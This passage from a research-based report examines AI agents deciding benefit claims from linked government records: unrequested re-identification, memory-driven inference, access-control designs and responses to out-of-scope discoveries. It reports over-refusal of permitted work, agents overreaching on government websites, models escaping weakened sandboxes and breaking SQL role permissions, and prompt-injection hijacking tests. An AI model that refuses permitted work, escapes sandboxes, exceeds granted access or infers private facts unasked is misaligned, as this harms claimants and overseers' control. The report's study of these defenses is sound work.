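Ko and colleagues then repeated the cases with a privacy-aware system prompt (standing instructions given to the agent before any request). They told the agents not to re-identify anyone in the anonymous table or use shared columns to match records. If a user asked for a specific person in that table, the agents were to refuse and offer group statistics instead.

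| Request | Model | Linkage with the prompt | Task success without it | Task success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Find anyone in both tables | o4-mini | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| | GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Find a named person | o4-mini | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
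| | GPT-5 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| | Claude 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.45 |

A few paragraphs of instructions removed most of the unrequested linking, and linkage fell to between 0 and 0.20 in every condition. The best result was for Claude 4.5 on the harmless analysis, where linkage fell from 0.77 to 0.07 and task success fell by only five points.

Task success fell much more when the user wanted a named person. Claude 4.5's fell from 0.99 to 0.45, which Ko and colleagues describe as over-refusal, meaning that it also declined work it was allowed to do. Part of that drop may have come from following instructions, because they had told it to refuse such searches. But GPT-5 had the same instructions, identified the person in only 2% of cases and still completed 82% of the tasks, so much of the work must have been possible without identifying anyone. The success measure covers only whether an agent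 completed its task, not how well.

A benefits office could not copy this prompt unchanged, because the subsidy agent has to find the claimant's insurance record. If the two agencies use different identity numbers, it can do that only by matching shared details such as name and birth date. Its instructions would have to distinguish the matches its mandate requires from those it excludes, and InferLink did not test such instructions. The prompt also described the exact behaviour the test measured. An agent that obeys a rule against re-identifying people might still remark on prenatal appointments in a file that already names the person.

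### What ten-row tables leave out

Two tables of ten rows have only a hundred possible pairs, and an agent can read all of them. In a national database, the same rare combination of details may fit several people. Ko and colleagues left out such near-duplicates to keep the effects of wording and column type easy to measure.

Every pair of tables also contained exactly one true match, so the linkage rates do not measure how often an agent would report a match when none existed. In the asthma example, a false match between a survey row and a claim would put a stranger's illness in the claimant's file.

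The rates for the harmless request may be too high or too low. Ko and colleagues say they designed their scripted conversations to elicit a guess about identity, so an agent might volunteer fewer names in response to a single plain question. But they could count only what the agent revealed. If it recognised someone and did not say so, they counted the case as safe, although the conclusion could still have affected its analysis.

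The models are also more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of InferLink on newer ones. The result is hard to predict because newer models are probably better at matching, but their developers may also have trained them to be more careful. The 2025 results do not suggest a simple trend, since GPT-5 could usually make the link but rarely did so unasked.

### Matching people in larger pools

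Ko and colleagues did test larger pools when they repeated a well-known attack. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov had shown that they could match anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on IMDb, a film website. In the new version, the agent received two to eight ratings from one user and had to find that user's full record in a pool of 1,000 anonymous users. The researchers had added errors, shifting about half of the ratings by one star and moving dates by up to 21 days.

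With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right user 79.2% of the time, against 56.0% for the classical method. The classical method sometimes ruled out the right person because it accepted dates only up to 14 days apart. Allowing 21 days raised its rate to 60.2%, which is a fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 found the right user 53.3% of the time, with large differences between samples, because it often left several candidates unresolved. With eight ratings, both agents and the classical method found the right user more than 97% of the time.

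GPT-5 is therefore clearly better than the classical method only when there is very little information to work with. The difference in effort may matter more to an agency. The classical method needs hand-tuned rules for comparing ratings and dates, whereas the agents worked from general instructions in plain language.

Language models can also match people from ordinary text, which would include a caseworker's notes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 members of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked an agent with web search to identify each person. It named 226 (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

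In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 forum accounts. A language model summarised each account, and a similarity search chose the 100 closest candidates for each profile. Other models then picked the most likely candidate and rated their confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An adaptation of the Netflix attack found 0.1%, but it is a weak baseline because it was built for film ratings rather than careers. The similarity search alone found 4.4%, which is a better baseline for judging how much the models' reasoning contributed.

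The system's success rate fell slowly as the pool of candidates grew. When the researchers allowed 10% of proposed matches to be wrong, the system found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. They estimate that it would still find about 45% among a million, though this extends the trend well beyond their data. Larger pools should make InferLink's kind of linkage harder, but these results suggest that they would not prevent it.

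These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do. People who publicly link their accounts have not tried to hide, and everyone in the main test had a true match in the pool. Even at 99% accuracy, an office that matched 100,000 people would link about 1,000 of them to someone else's records.

Lermen and colleagues argue that a skilled investigator could find everything the models find, and that the models only reduce the effort involved. The German constitutional court was also concerned about this effect in police software. In all of these matching experiments, however, the researchers asked for the match. The results show what an agent can do with a pool of thousands, but InferLink is still the better evidence of what it does unasked.

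### Inferences that build up in memory

An agent that keeps notes can collect facts about a person without trying to identify them. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated this with newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. One model played a member of the public and was given 24 attributes of a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, including income, disability and citizenship. Another model played a support agent that helped the simulated person in 80 separate sessions. Its instructions neither encouraged nor discouraged guessing about the user.

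The support agent's model wrote a summary after every session. Only in some runs could the agent read the earlier summaries while it talked to the user. After every fifth session, Kaneko and colleagues gave the model all the summaries so far and asked it to infer the 24 attributes. They did this for 300 simulated people and four models.

In later sessions, the summaries revealed more about the user when the agent could read its notes. This held for all four models, and the gap generally widened over time. At first, memory could have the opposite effect because it made the conversations shorter. With one model, the summaries revealed less for up to about half of the run.

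The extra information came from ordinary helpfulness. In one simulation, a user mentioned changing shifts and the agent noted it. In a later session, the agent assumed the user worked shifts, and the user agreed and added a detail, which the agent also noted. About 38% of responses from agents with memory mentioned something they could know only from an earlier session. Users revealed an exact attribute in 18.5% of their later messages to these agents, compared with 12.1% for agents without memory. The rates were almost the same in opening messages, which users wrote before the agent had said anything.

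If users corrected a wrong assumption, they disclosed the right answer, but if they ignored it, the mistake stayed in the notes. Refusing to answer could also be revealing. In runs where users tried not to state their attributes, non-citizens declined to discuss citizenship 19 percentage points more often than citizens did, and a refusal made the model more likely to guess that the user was not a citizen. The claimant with the lapsed permit would face the same problem if the subsidy agent also answered claimants' questions.

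A short instruction also helped here. When Kaneko and colleagues told the agent not to state or assume any of the user's attributes, the summaries revealed about as much as they did without memory, and the agent kept most of the improvement in its answers. Filtering what users said or anonymising the notes lost much of that improvement. Controlling what the agent brings up is therefore better than cleaning its notes afterwards, at least in conversations of this kind.

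Most of this evidence comes from conversations between language models, although a pilot with eight human users had similar results. The subsidy agent would also spend more time reading records than chatting. But the summaries included guesses that the agent had made and the user had not corrected, even though the model was instructed to record only what the user said. In a benefits office, a guess that someone "probably lives alone" could appear in next winter's claim as an established fact.

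### Several agents pooling their answers

An agency might try to avoid these problems by dividing the work among three agents. One would read the benefits records, another would read the vehicle and licence records, and the third would decide the claim from their reports.

Suppose a foreign resident's driving licence in this country expires with the residence permit. The benefits agent reports that a payment stopped on 30 June, and the vehicle agent reports that the claimant's licence expired on 30 June. Payments stop for many reasons and licences expire routinely, so neither report alone reveals much. The deciding agent receives both and can infer that the permit has lapsed. An auditor who checked each report separately would find nothing wrong.

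Lahjouji and Colaco treat databases, files, memory and messages between agents as places where data can leak. They count compositional leakage and inference across sessions as the least-protected risks. InferLink gives both tables to one agent, so it does not measure compositional leakage across agents. A test that did would have to score the information the agents hold together.

### The missing test on government records

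No study found so far has tested agents on real linked government records. Lahjouji and Colaco also found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy. Such tests are difficult because realistic anonymous records with known identities are scarce and risky to release, which Ko and colleagues also give as their reason for inventing tables. An agency that already holds linked data could run such a test internally, but it would need a legal basis for using people's records this way.

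Government data would change the kind of risk as well as its scale. The subsidy agent already knows who the claimant is, so the main danger is that it will infer a pregnancy or a lapsed permit, rather than that it will identify the person behind a record. The memory simulations are closer to this case than InferLink is, because they measure inferences about personal attributes. But their agents learned from what users chose to say, whereas claimants don't choose what appears in their insurance files and may not know what is there.

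### Inference and overreach

An agent overreaches when it opens or uses data its operators did not mean to let it access. A forbidden inference is a different failure because it needs no access beyond what the agency has granted.

Overreach has attracted more public attention. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed public data on US government websites in unexpected ways, but it found no access to non-public information at the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) investigated similar incidents in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* and also found no case of agents obtaining non-public information.

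In November 2026, Anthropic published figures from sandboxes (isolated test environments) that it had deliberately weakened. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models, according to *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026).

Even a very low rate of overreach would show only that the subsidy agent was unlikely to break into a table the agency had closed to it. It would not show how the agent would use the health-insurance table, which the agency opened on purpose.

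## What can access control enforce, and where does it stop?

An agency can let the subsidy agent count dependants by opening the column of the health-insurance table that lists them, while keeping the column of appointments closed. The agent then cannot infer a pregnancy from appointments, however capable the model is. The task limits what access control can do, because the agent has to read some data to decide a claim.

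### Permissions by role

Most organisations use role-based access control (RBAC), which attaches permissions to job roles and assigns people to those roles. An agency that hires fifty caseworkers can give them all one role instead of writing fifty lists of permissions. A role's policy is a set of (table, column, operation) triples, such as (insurance, dependants, read). The database runs a query only if the policy contains every triple the query needs.

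Granting access by role is too coarse for the subsidy agent. If its role includes reading the dependants column, it can look up the dependants of everyone the insurer covers, including people who have never claimed a subsidy. The agent also keeps this permission after it has decided the claim.

### Permissions by attribute

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) decides each permission at the moment of the request. The standard description is Special Publication 800-162 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014). It lists four kinds of attribute that a system can check against its policy. They describe the subject (whoever makes the request), the object (the data), the requested operation and, in some cases, the environment, such as the time of day.

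A rule for the subsidy agent might look like this:

```
PERMIT the query if
    subject:      the requester is the subsidy agent,
                  and claim C is assigned to it
    object:       every record belongs to the claimant in C,
                  and every column is one of
                  {monthly income, number of dependants, current address}
    operation:    read
    environment:  claim C is still undecided
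OTHERWISE refuse
```

While working on claim 4417, the agent sends two queries about the claimant's insurance record.

| Condition | Read the number of dependants | Read appointments since March |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 4417 is assigned to the agent | Yes | Yes |
| The record belongs to the claimant | Yes | Yes |
| The column is on the list | Yes | No |
| The operation is a read | Yes | Yes |
| The claim is undecided | Yes | Yes |
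| Result | Permitted | Refused |

The rule would also refuse a search for other people's cars at the claimant's address, because those records do not belong to the claimant. If the agency wants the agent to look for unregistered adults, it has to add a rule allowing that search. Writing the rules therefore forces the agency to decide whether the mandate covers such searches, which it might otherwise have left vague.

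NIST has also built an example ABAC system from commercial products, with separate components for deciding on requests, enforcing the decisions and managing the rules. In the subsidy case, the agent's query would go to an enforcement point in front of the database. The enforcement point would send the details to a decision point, which would look up the claim in the case-management system, apply the rule and return "permit" or "refuse". The enforcement point would then run the query or reject it. The agent must have no other route to the data, so it cannot have its own database password.

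In a federated system, the health insurer could run the decision point itself and keep control of its records. But it would still depend on the energy agency to confirm that claim 4417 is genuine and undecided. An official who opened a false claim in a neighbour's name could read the neighbour's data without breaking the rule.

### Purpose attached to the data

Purpose can be one of the attributes in such a rule. Database researchers proposed storing it with the data more than a decade before NIST's guide. *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), by Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM, argued that database systems should take responsibility for the privacy of the data they manage, much as the Hippocratic Oath requires of doctors. According to eWeek's *Data Security Oath*, each piece of data would have a policy specifying why the owner collected the data, who may receive it, how long the owner may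 keep it and which users may see it.

Ji-Won Byun and Ninghui Li developed the idea into purpose-based access control, in which data carries its allowed purposes and each request must state one. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Share No More Than the Request Requires*, credit them with formalising it through purpose hierarchies, which arrange purposes in a tree from general to specific. The energy agency's tree might be:

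```
Energy support
├── Deciding claims
│   ├── Checking income
│   ├── Checking household size
│   └── Checking address
└── Forecasting demand
```

If the insurer allows use of its dependants column for "deciding claims", a request for "checking household size" passes because that purpose falls under "deciding claims" in the purpose hierarchy. A request for "forecasting demand" fails. If the insurer had instead allowed "energy support", which covers both purposes, both requests would pass, so a broad label removes most of the protection.

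The database can enforce the labels by rewriting queries before it runs them, so existing applications need no changes. If the agent asks for the claimant's whole insurance record to check household size, the database returns the number of dependants and leaves the appointments blank. It has to blank them before it applies any filter. Otherwise the agent could filter for a prenatal appointment and learn whether the claimant had one from whether a row came back.

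Blanks can also mislead an agent. Suppose the insurer hides information about the dependants of a claimant under police protection. The agent might read the blank as zero, apply the income limit for a single person and refuse the claim. The database could return "withheld" instead, but that would reveal that the record contains protected information.

### Who states the purpose?

The central weakness of purpose-based access control is that the requester declares the purpose. If the subsidy agent attaches "checking household size" to every query, the database cannot detect that one of them served another purpose. The agent might mislabel a query without intending to deceive, by reusing the label from its previous step. An administrator can limit which purposes each role may state, which would stop the agent from claiming to investigate crimes but not from choosing the wrong purpose among those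 it is allowed.

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools that controls which tools the agent can use for each request. The gateway derives a short-lived certificate from the user's current request. The certificate lists the kinds of action the request justifies, the records it covers and when it expires. The gateway hides any tool the certificate does not cover and checks the details of each call the agent proposes. For example, if a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the gateway hides the export tool, even though the agent's login normally allows exports.

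A certificate can only narrow the agent's standing permissions, so a mistaken one cannot give the agent extra access. The gateway reads only the user's own message when it derives a certificate, so an instruction in a document the agent opens, such as one to export every record, cannot widen the certificate. For a task with several stages, the gateway issues a new certificate at each stage, so that permission to look for duplicate records does not include permission to delete them.

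Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which language models carried out invented tasks from start to finish, and no unsafe action went through. The gateway still accepted proposals that went beyond the user's request, at rates of 9% to 27%, but only as drafts, which it did not execute. A further correction step eliminated these drafts but made the system much less useful. They conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making the certificates precise enough.

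Matching a certificate to a request should be easier in a benefits office, where the agent's work usually starts from a claim number instead of a sentence. The case-management system could issue a standard certificate for "decide claim 4417" without a language model having to interpret anything. The difficulty returns if an official types "see if anything looks wrong with this household", because a certificate that matched this request would be very broad. Zhu and Wang's proposal moves the choice of purpose from the agent to whoever instructs it, but cannot establish that this person's purpose is lawful.

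### Do models follow the permissions in their prompts?

A simpler approach is to put the permissions in the prompt and rely on the model to write only permitted queries. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei and Yang, 2026) tests how well this works. Text-to-SQL means translating an ordinary question into SQL, the standard language for database queries.

Fei and Yang took questions about 53 databases from three existing collections. They had a language model invent plausible roles for each database, and kept a set of roles only if at least three of four expert reviewers approved it. Pairing the questions with the roles produced 21,502 test cases. In each case, the model being tested received a question, a description of the database and the role's permissions. It had to write a query that respected the permissions, or refuse if the question required forbidden data.

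The table shows how often a model broke the rules, as a share of all cases. Spider has the simplest databases, BIRD has larger and messier ones, and LiveSQLBench imitates work in large organisations, including tasks that change the data.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.6% | 12.7% | 19.7% |
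| Snowflake-R1-7b | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

Snowflake-R1-7b, a small open model that specialises in SQL, almost never refused. It broke the rules in about 65% of the BIRD cases, roughly the same share as called for a refusal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the rules less often than GPT-5 on the two harder collections, but it wrongly refused 8.6% of cases on LiveSQLBench, compared with 4.5% for GPT-5.

On average across the models, violations became more common as the correct query joined more tables. This is a bad sign for linked datasets, where almost every useful query joins tables.

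The violation rates overstate how much data would leak. They include cases where the model should have refused but instead wrote a query using only permitted columns. These cases made up about 65% of GPT-5-mini's violations on BIRD, and they would produce a wrong answer without disclosing anything forbidden. Fei and Yang also scored the queries that models wrote, not what a database would have returned. A database that enforced the role's permissions would block the forbidden columns, unless the agent used a shared login with broader permissions than the role.

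When Fei and Yang left the forbidden columns out of the prompt, four open models broke the rules less often, but still did so in 29% to 55% of BIRD cases. GPT-5-mini broke them more often, going from 12.7% to 26.8%. It often answered from the remaining columns, and it tried to use real but forbidden columns about twice as often as before, by guessing their names.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, reduced one open model's violations on Spider from 50% to 6%. It also raised the model's wrongful refusals from zero to 20% of all cases. Another fine-tuned model also broke the rules much less often on LiveSQLBench, which was not part of its training, but it correctly answered only 3.5% of the permitted questions there, down from 10.5%.

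The commercial models in the test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. Even a perfect score would not show that a model stays within its purpose limits, because Fei and Yang did not measure whether models infer restricted data from permitted data. An agent that worked out a hidden salary from permitted wages and hours would count as fully compliant.

### Blocking columns as the model writes

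Other researchers have enforced access rules without relying on the model's judgement. A language model writes a query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring the possible next tokens and selecting one. Constrained decoding removes some of these options before the model selects.

*Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses this method in a system called PCC-SQL. PCC-SQL tracks which part of the query the model is writing. When a column name comes next, it sets the score of every forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model cannot select one. If no permitted column is left, the system refuses. Whether a column is forbidden depends on its label and on how the query would use it.

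| Label | Show in results | Filter or join on it | Count, sum or average it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Condition-only | No | Yes | No |
| Aggregate-only | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden | No | No | No |

PCC-SQL never produced a query that broke these rules in tests with three open models on three benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the rules only in its prompt, broke them in 20% of cases on one benchmark. When the researchers pointed out its violations and gave it up to three more tries, the rate fell to 0.5%.

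An agency could also reach zero violations by checking each finished query and rejecting any that broke the rules, but PCC-SQL returns more usable queries. With its best model, it produced a compliant query that ran without errors in 89% of cases on the same benchmark, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.5 with retries.

However, some of those queries answered a different question from the one the user asked. If a user asked for each employee's salary and the rules allowed only averages, Miyamoto and colleagues counted a query for the average as a success, whereas Fei and Yang would have counted it as a failure to refuse. Fei and Yang's standard suits a benefits office better, because an agent that needs one claimant's income cannot use a regional average. Even when the question had a permissible answer, the largest model with PCC-SQL got the right result only 48% of the time on the easier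 of two benchmarks and 18% on the harder.

PCC-SQL adds little computation, but it needs direct access to the model's token scores. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore could not apply it to the commercial models they tested, and an agency would probably have to run an open model itself. The method also handles only basic SQL and checks each query separately.

A single compliant query can disclose what a label is supposed to protect. Suppose income is aggregate-only and claim numbers are public. The agent may ask for the average income of everyone with claim number 4417, which is the income of one person. If the permit's expiry date is condition-only, the agent may ask for the claimant's name if the permit expired before today. A returned row would reveal that the permit has expired, although the date never appears in the results. "Zero leakage" in this test means only that the model never used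 a column in a way its label forbids.

### Turning a policy into database views

A view is a stored query that users can treat as a table, and a database can let them read the view without opening the tables behind it. An agency might have a policy that the health insurer may disclose the number of a claimant's dependants so that the energy agency can decide an open claim. In SQL, the view could be:

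```
CREATE VIEW dependants_for_open_claims AS
SELECT c.claim_id, COUNT(d.person_id) AS dependants
FROM open_claims c
LEFT JOIN insured_dependants d ON d.policyholder_id = c.claimant_id
GROUP BY c.claim_id;
```

The view contains one number for each open claim, and no names or appointments.

*PIMENTO* (Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) automates this for policies written in ordinary language. It answers questions about collections of text, which it first converts into a database. A language model translates each clause of the policy into views that specify the parameters of contextual integrity, such as the sender and the recipient. When a query arrives, the database finds the data the policy permits, removes anything it prohibits and answers from the rest. The language model plays no part in this filtering, and officials can inspect the views before anyone uses them.

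Sadia and colleagues tested the system with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 450 queries about health care, consumer data and children's data. The table gives the share of responses that revealed prohibited information.

| Method | Health care | Consumer data | Children's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the model's prompt | 18.0% | 52.3% | 44.3% |
| PIMENTO | 0.0% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| PIMENTO with correct views | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

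Errors in translating the policy were common and caused all of PIMENTO's leaks. The translations scored 68% for health care, 71% for consumer data and 90% for children's data, where 100% means a perfect match with views written by people. The errors may have caused few leaks because a missing permission withholds data instead of releasing it. This comparison does not count answers that PIMENTO withheld by mistake, which in a benefits office could mean refusing an eligible family. An agency could avoid much of the problem by having a lawyer and a database engineer check each view, since the policy for one subsidy should need only a few views.

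PIMENTO can also combine views with differential privacy when a user wants a total. It treats the records the user is allowed to see as already known and adds only enough noise to protect the others. When the policy let the user see 90% of the main records, the average noise fell by 11% to 56%, depending on the dataset. This could help an official who forecasts heating demand and is allowed to see exact figures for some households.

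PIMENTO still takes the user's declared purpose as given, a weakness it shares with earlier purpose-based systems. But it does block one type of inference. If the policy prohibits disclosing HIV status, and a patient's diagnosis determines that status, PIMENTO prohibits disclosing the diagnosis too, provided someone has recorded that link in the database. It suits fixed links better than patterns that are only suggestive, such as a benefit that stopped on the day a permit expired. Because it works by blocking access to the column that reveals the protected information, it cannot help when the agent needs that column.

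### Labels that follow the data

Permissions and views control what an agent reads. Information-flow control also attaches labels that follow the data through a computation, and uses them to block the data from reaching unauthorised outputs.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe a monitor for agents called FORGE that can enforce such rules. It records each message, tool call and result, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before the agent takes an action with outside effects, such as sending an email, the monitor checks the action and its history. Rules for the subsidy agent could be:

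```
An item is health-derived if it comes from the insurance records.
An item is health-derived if it depends on a health-derived item.
Block any message to a caseworker that is health-derived.
```

Suppose the agent can read the whole insurance record, writes "probably pregnant" in its notes, and later uses the notes to draft a message to a caseworker. The notes inherit the record's health label and the message inherits it from the notes, so the monitor blocks the message. The block depends only on the label, so rewording the message would make no difference. Information-flow control is therefore better suited to inferences than column permissions are, because a conclusion inherits the label even when no column contains that conclusion.

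The same rules would block the message "household of three", which depends on the same record. The agency would need an exception, such as a small trusted program that reads the record and releases only the number of dependants, without the label. If the program accepts only a claim number from the agent, the agent cannot use it to pass on a remark about pregnancy. Each such exception takes work to design, and a careless one would let the health data out.

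Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which hidden instructions try to hijack an agent. FORGE stopped about as many attacks as an existing form of information-flow control and let agents complete substantially more of their work. Its guarantee holds only if the rules reflect what the agency wants, the monitor intercepts every relevant action, and the record of what influenced each action is accurate. These conditions are demanding, but engineers can check them without predicting what the model will do.

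The decision on the claim needs an exception too, because it must depend on the claimant's records. If the agent refuses the claim because it inferred that the claimant's permit had lapsed, but gives "income too high" as the reason, the monitor has no basis for blocking the refusal.

### What remains when every permission is right

Even if the agency uses all of these controls and they work perfectly, the agent still has to read the claimant's income, household size and address. The controls limit it to those three facts about one claimant while the claim is open, and allow it to return only a decision and a standard reason.

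A claimant's income, address and household size can each support an inference outside the agent's mandate. If a claimant's monthly income falls to exactly the standard rate of maternity pay, the claimant is probably pregnant or has recently given birth. Blocking access to the appointments column removes only one way of reaching that conclusion. The address may belong to a women's refuge or a reception centre for asylum seekers. A change in household size from two to one may mean a death or a separation.

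The agency could reduce the risk by giving the agent answers instead of values. A fixed program could read the income and report only whether it is below the limit, and another could confirm that the address matches the claim. Khanzadeh and colleagues similarly recommend releasing only the smallest part of a record needed for the request. But they list inference from data already released as a risk that their access controls don't address.

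Yes-or-no answers might be enough for routine claims, but a simple program could then decide them without an agent. An agent is more useful when the records disagree. For example, the tax office might report last year's income while the claimant says their pay has since fallen. To resolve this, the agent has to look at recent monthly payments, which in this example show a drop to the maternity rate. The agent is permitted to run that query whether it uses the payments only to calculate income or also to infer a pregnancy, so checking the query alone cannot distinguish the two uses.

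## What should the agent do when it notices something outside its mandate?

Once an agent notices that a claimant's pay has fallen to the maternity rate, the agency can still decide what the agent should do with that information, but it is too late to prevent the discovery by blocking access to the table.

The pregnancy, the lapsed permit and the unregistered adult do not involve urgent danger, but a fourth case might. Suppose the agent is counting dependants in the insurance records and sees that three hospitals have treated a four-year-old for fractures within eight months. Someone may be hurting the child, or the child may have brittle bones.

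### Six possible responses

The table runs from the response that reveals least to the one that reveals most.

| Response | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the query that would reveal the fact | Privacy, even from the agent | The agent may miss evidence that the claim needs |
| Read the data but leave the inference undrawn | The claimant, if the agent complies | Nobody can confirm that it complied |
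| Leave the inference unrecorded and unused | The case file and the decision | Someone in danger gets no help |
| Tell the supervising official that something out of scope arose, without saying what | The details, at first | The official goes looking for them |
| Disclose it to that official | Human judgement about what to do | A caseworker learns something the claim does not require |
| Report it to another authority | Someone in danger, even if the official would do nothing | A mistake is hard to undo, and nobody at the agency approved the report |

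Avoiding the query works only if the agent doesn't need the data. It can do without the treatment records, but it needs the monthly payments to handle an income dispute.

Even a notice without details can expose what the agent found. If the agent sends a notice only when it has found something, a caseworker who receives it learns that there is something to find about this claimant, just as an auditor's refusals can give away the answer. The caseworker can then open the file and see the appointments within a minute. The notice protects the details only if it goes to someone who does not decide the claim and the caseworker never learns that the agent sent it.

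Reporting to another authority is the hardest step to reverse. In 2022 *The New York Times* described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as abuse, and the company reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

### Why one rule does not fit all four cases

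A rule that the agent must never report anything outside its mandate works for the pregnancy, because the claimant already knows about it, the scheme's rules do not mention it, and nobody suffers if the agent ignores it. But the same rule would leave the four-year-old without help.

The agent could instead be required to tell its supervisor about anything unusual. This would work for the unregistered adult, because household size helps decide the claim and the official can ask the claimant who lives there. But telling the supervisor about the pregnancy would itself break contextual integrity. Telling the supervisor about the lapsed permit could do more damage, because under a law like section 87 of Germany's Residence Act, it could trigger a duty to notify the immigration authorities.

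A rule to report possible crimes would cover both the permit and the fractures wherever overstaying is an offence. A rule to report only serious harm would distinguish between them, but the agent would have to decide what counts as serious. Some officials would say it is serious for an unlawful resident to draw public money, while others would say the serious harm is the detention that the agent would cause by reporting the person.

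The cases therefore differ in whether the fact is relevant to the claim and whether silence would leave someone else in danger. The unregistered adult is relevant to the claim, and silence about the child would leave the child in danger. The pregnancy meets neither criterion, and neither does the permit, unless the scheme's rules make payment depend on residence status.

### The arguments for silence

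People gave their records to the insurer so that it would pay for treatment, and they applied to the energy agency for help with heating. They did not agree to an inspection of their family life. One objection is that consent was never very real here, since tax and insurance records are largely compulsory. A stronger objection is that a parent's expectations do not bind the child, who agreed to nothing and may need protection from the parent. This second objection defeats the argument from consent in the fourth case, but it does not count against staying silent about the pregnancy, where there is no other person to protect.

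Reporting can also drive people away from services. In an Urban Institute survey, about one in seven adults in US immigrant families said they or a relative had avoided a benefit programme in 2018 for fear of losing the chance of a green card. In 2011, Germany exempted schools from the section 87 reporting duty so that parents without papers could enrol their children. A heating office known to report lapsed permits would probably lose eligible claimants too, including lawful residents who share a home with someone whose status is uncertain.

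However, this evidence concerns immigration, and a narrow exception might not have the same effect. For example, doctors in many countries must report suspected child abuse, and most parents still bring injured children to them. This is a good reason to keep any list of reportable matters short and public.

### What happens across a million claims

The most serious argument for silence concerns errors. Suppose the agency handles claims from a million households, and someone is injuring a child in 100 of them. The pattern the agent treats as a warning sign has a specificity of 99%, meaning that it raises no alarm in 99% of the households where nothing is wrong, and a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90 of the 100 real cases.

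The other 999,900 households then produce 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about one in 112. The result depends heavily on how common the problem is. For comparison, the last row shows the result when the same signal is used for unregistered adults, assuming that 5% of households have one.

| What the agent looks for | True cases | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
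|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured child | 100 | 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Injured child | 100 | 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Injured child | 100 | 99.99% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Unregistered adult | 50,000 | 99% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

All these rates are invented, and a pattern of fractures might be a more or less accurate sign. But even with a specificity of 99.99%, which would be extraordinary for a guess from billing records, the agent would be wrong more often than right when it raised a concern. Requiring two warning signs helps less than it seems to, because their errors may have the same cause. If the insurer has merged two children's files, every sign drawn from the merged file will be unreliable.

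An agent that decides all one million claims and reacts to every suspicious record is screening the population, even if it only comes across those records while deciding claims. A caseworker who handles a few hundred files a year and reports one strange case is using judgement on a small scale.

One reply is that a false alarm does little harm if the follow-up is unintrusive. A trained reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,089 alarms would need about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Finding 90 injured children would be worth far more than the reviewer's salary. If social workers visited every family instead, they would frighten 111 innocent families for each injured child they found.

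This reply is fairly convincing, but the review has drawbacks. Someone has to read the medical records of nearly 10,000 families who have done nothing wrong. People are also bad at spotting rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures for a target missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading case files is a different task, but a reviewer who has dismissed 111 alarms in a row may well dismiss the next one even if it is real.

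Allegheny County in Pennsylvania reduces the problem by running its screening tool only after someone has called its child abuse hotline. Since 2016 the county has used the tool to score possible cases of abuse and neglect from linked public records. If one call in twenty concerned a child in real danger, the signal in the table would be right 83% of the time, as it is for unregistered adults.

### The arguments for reporting

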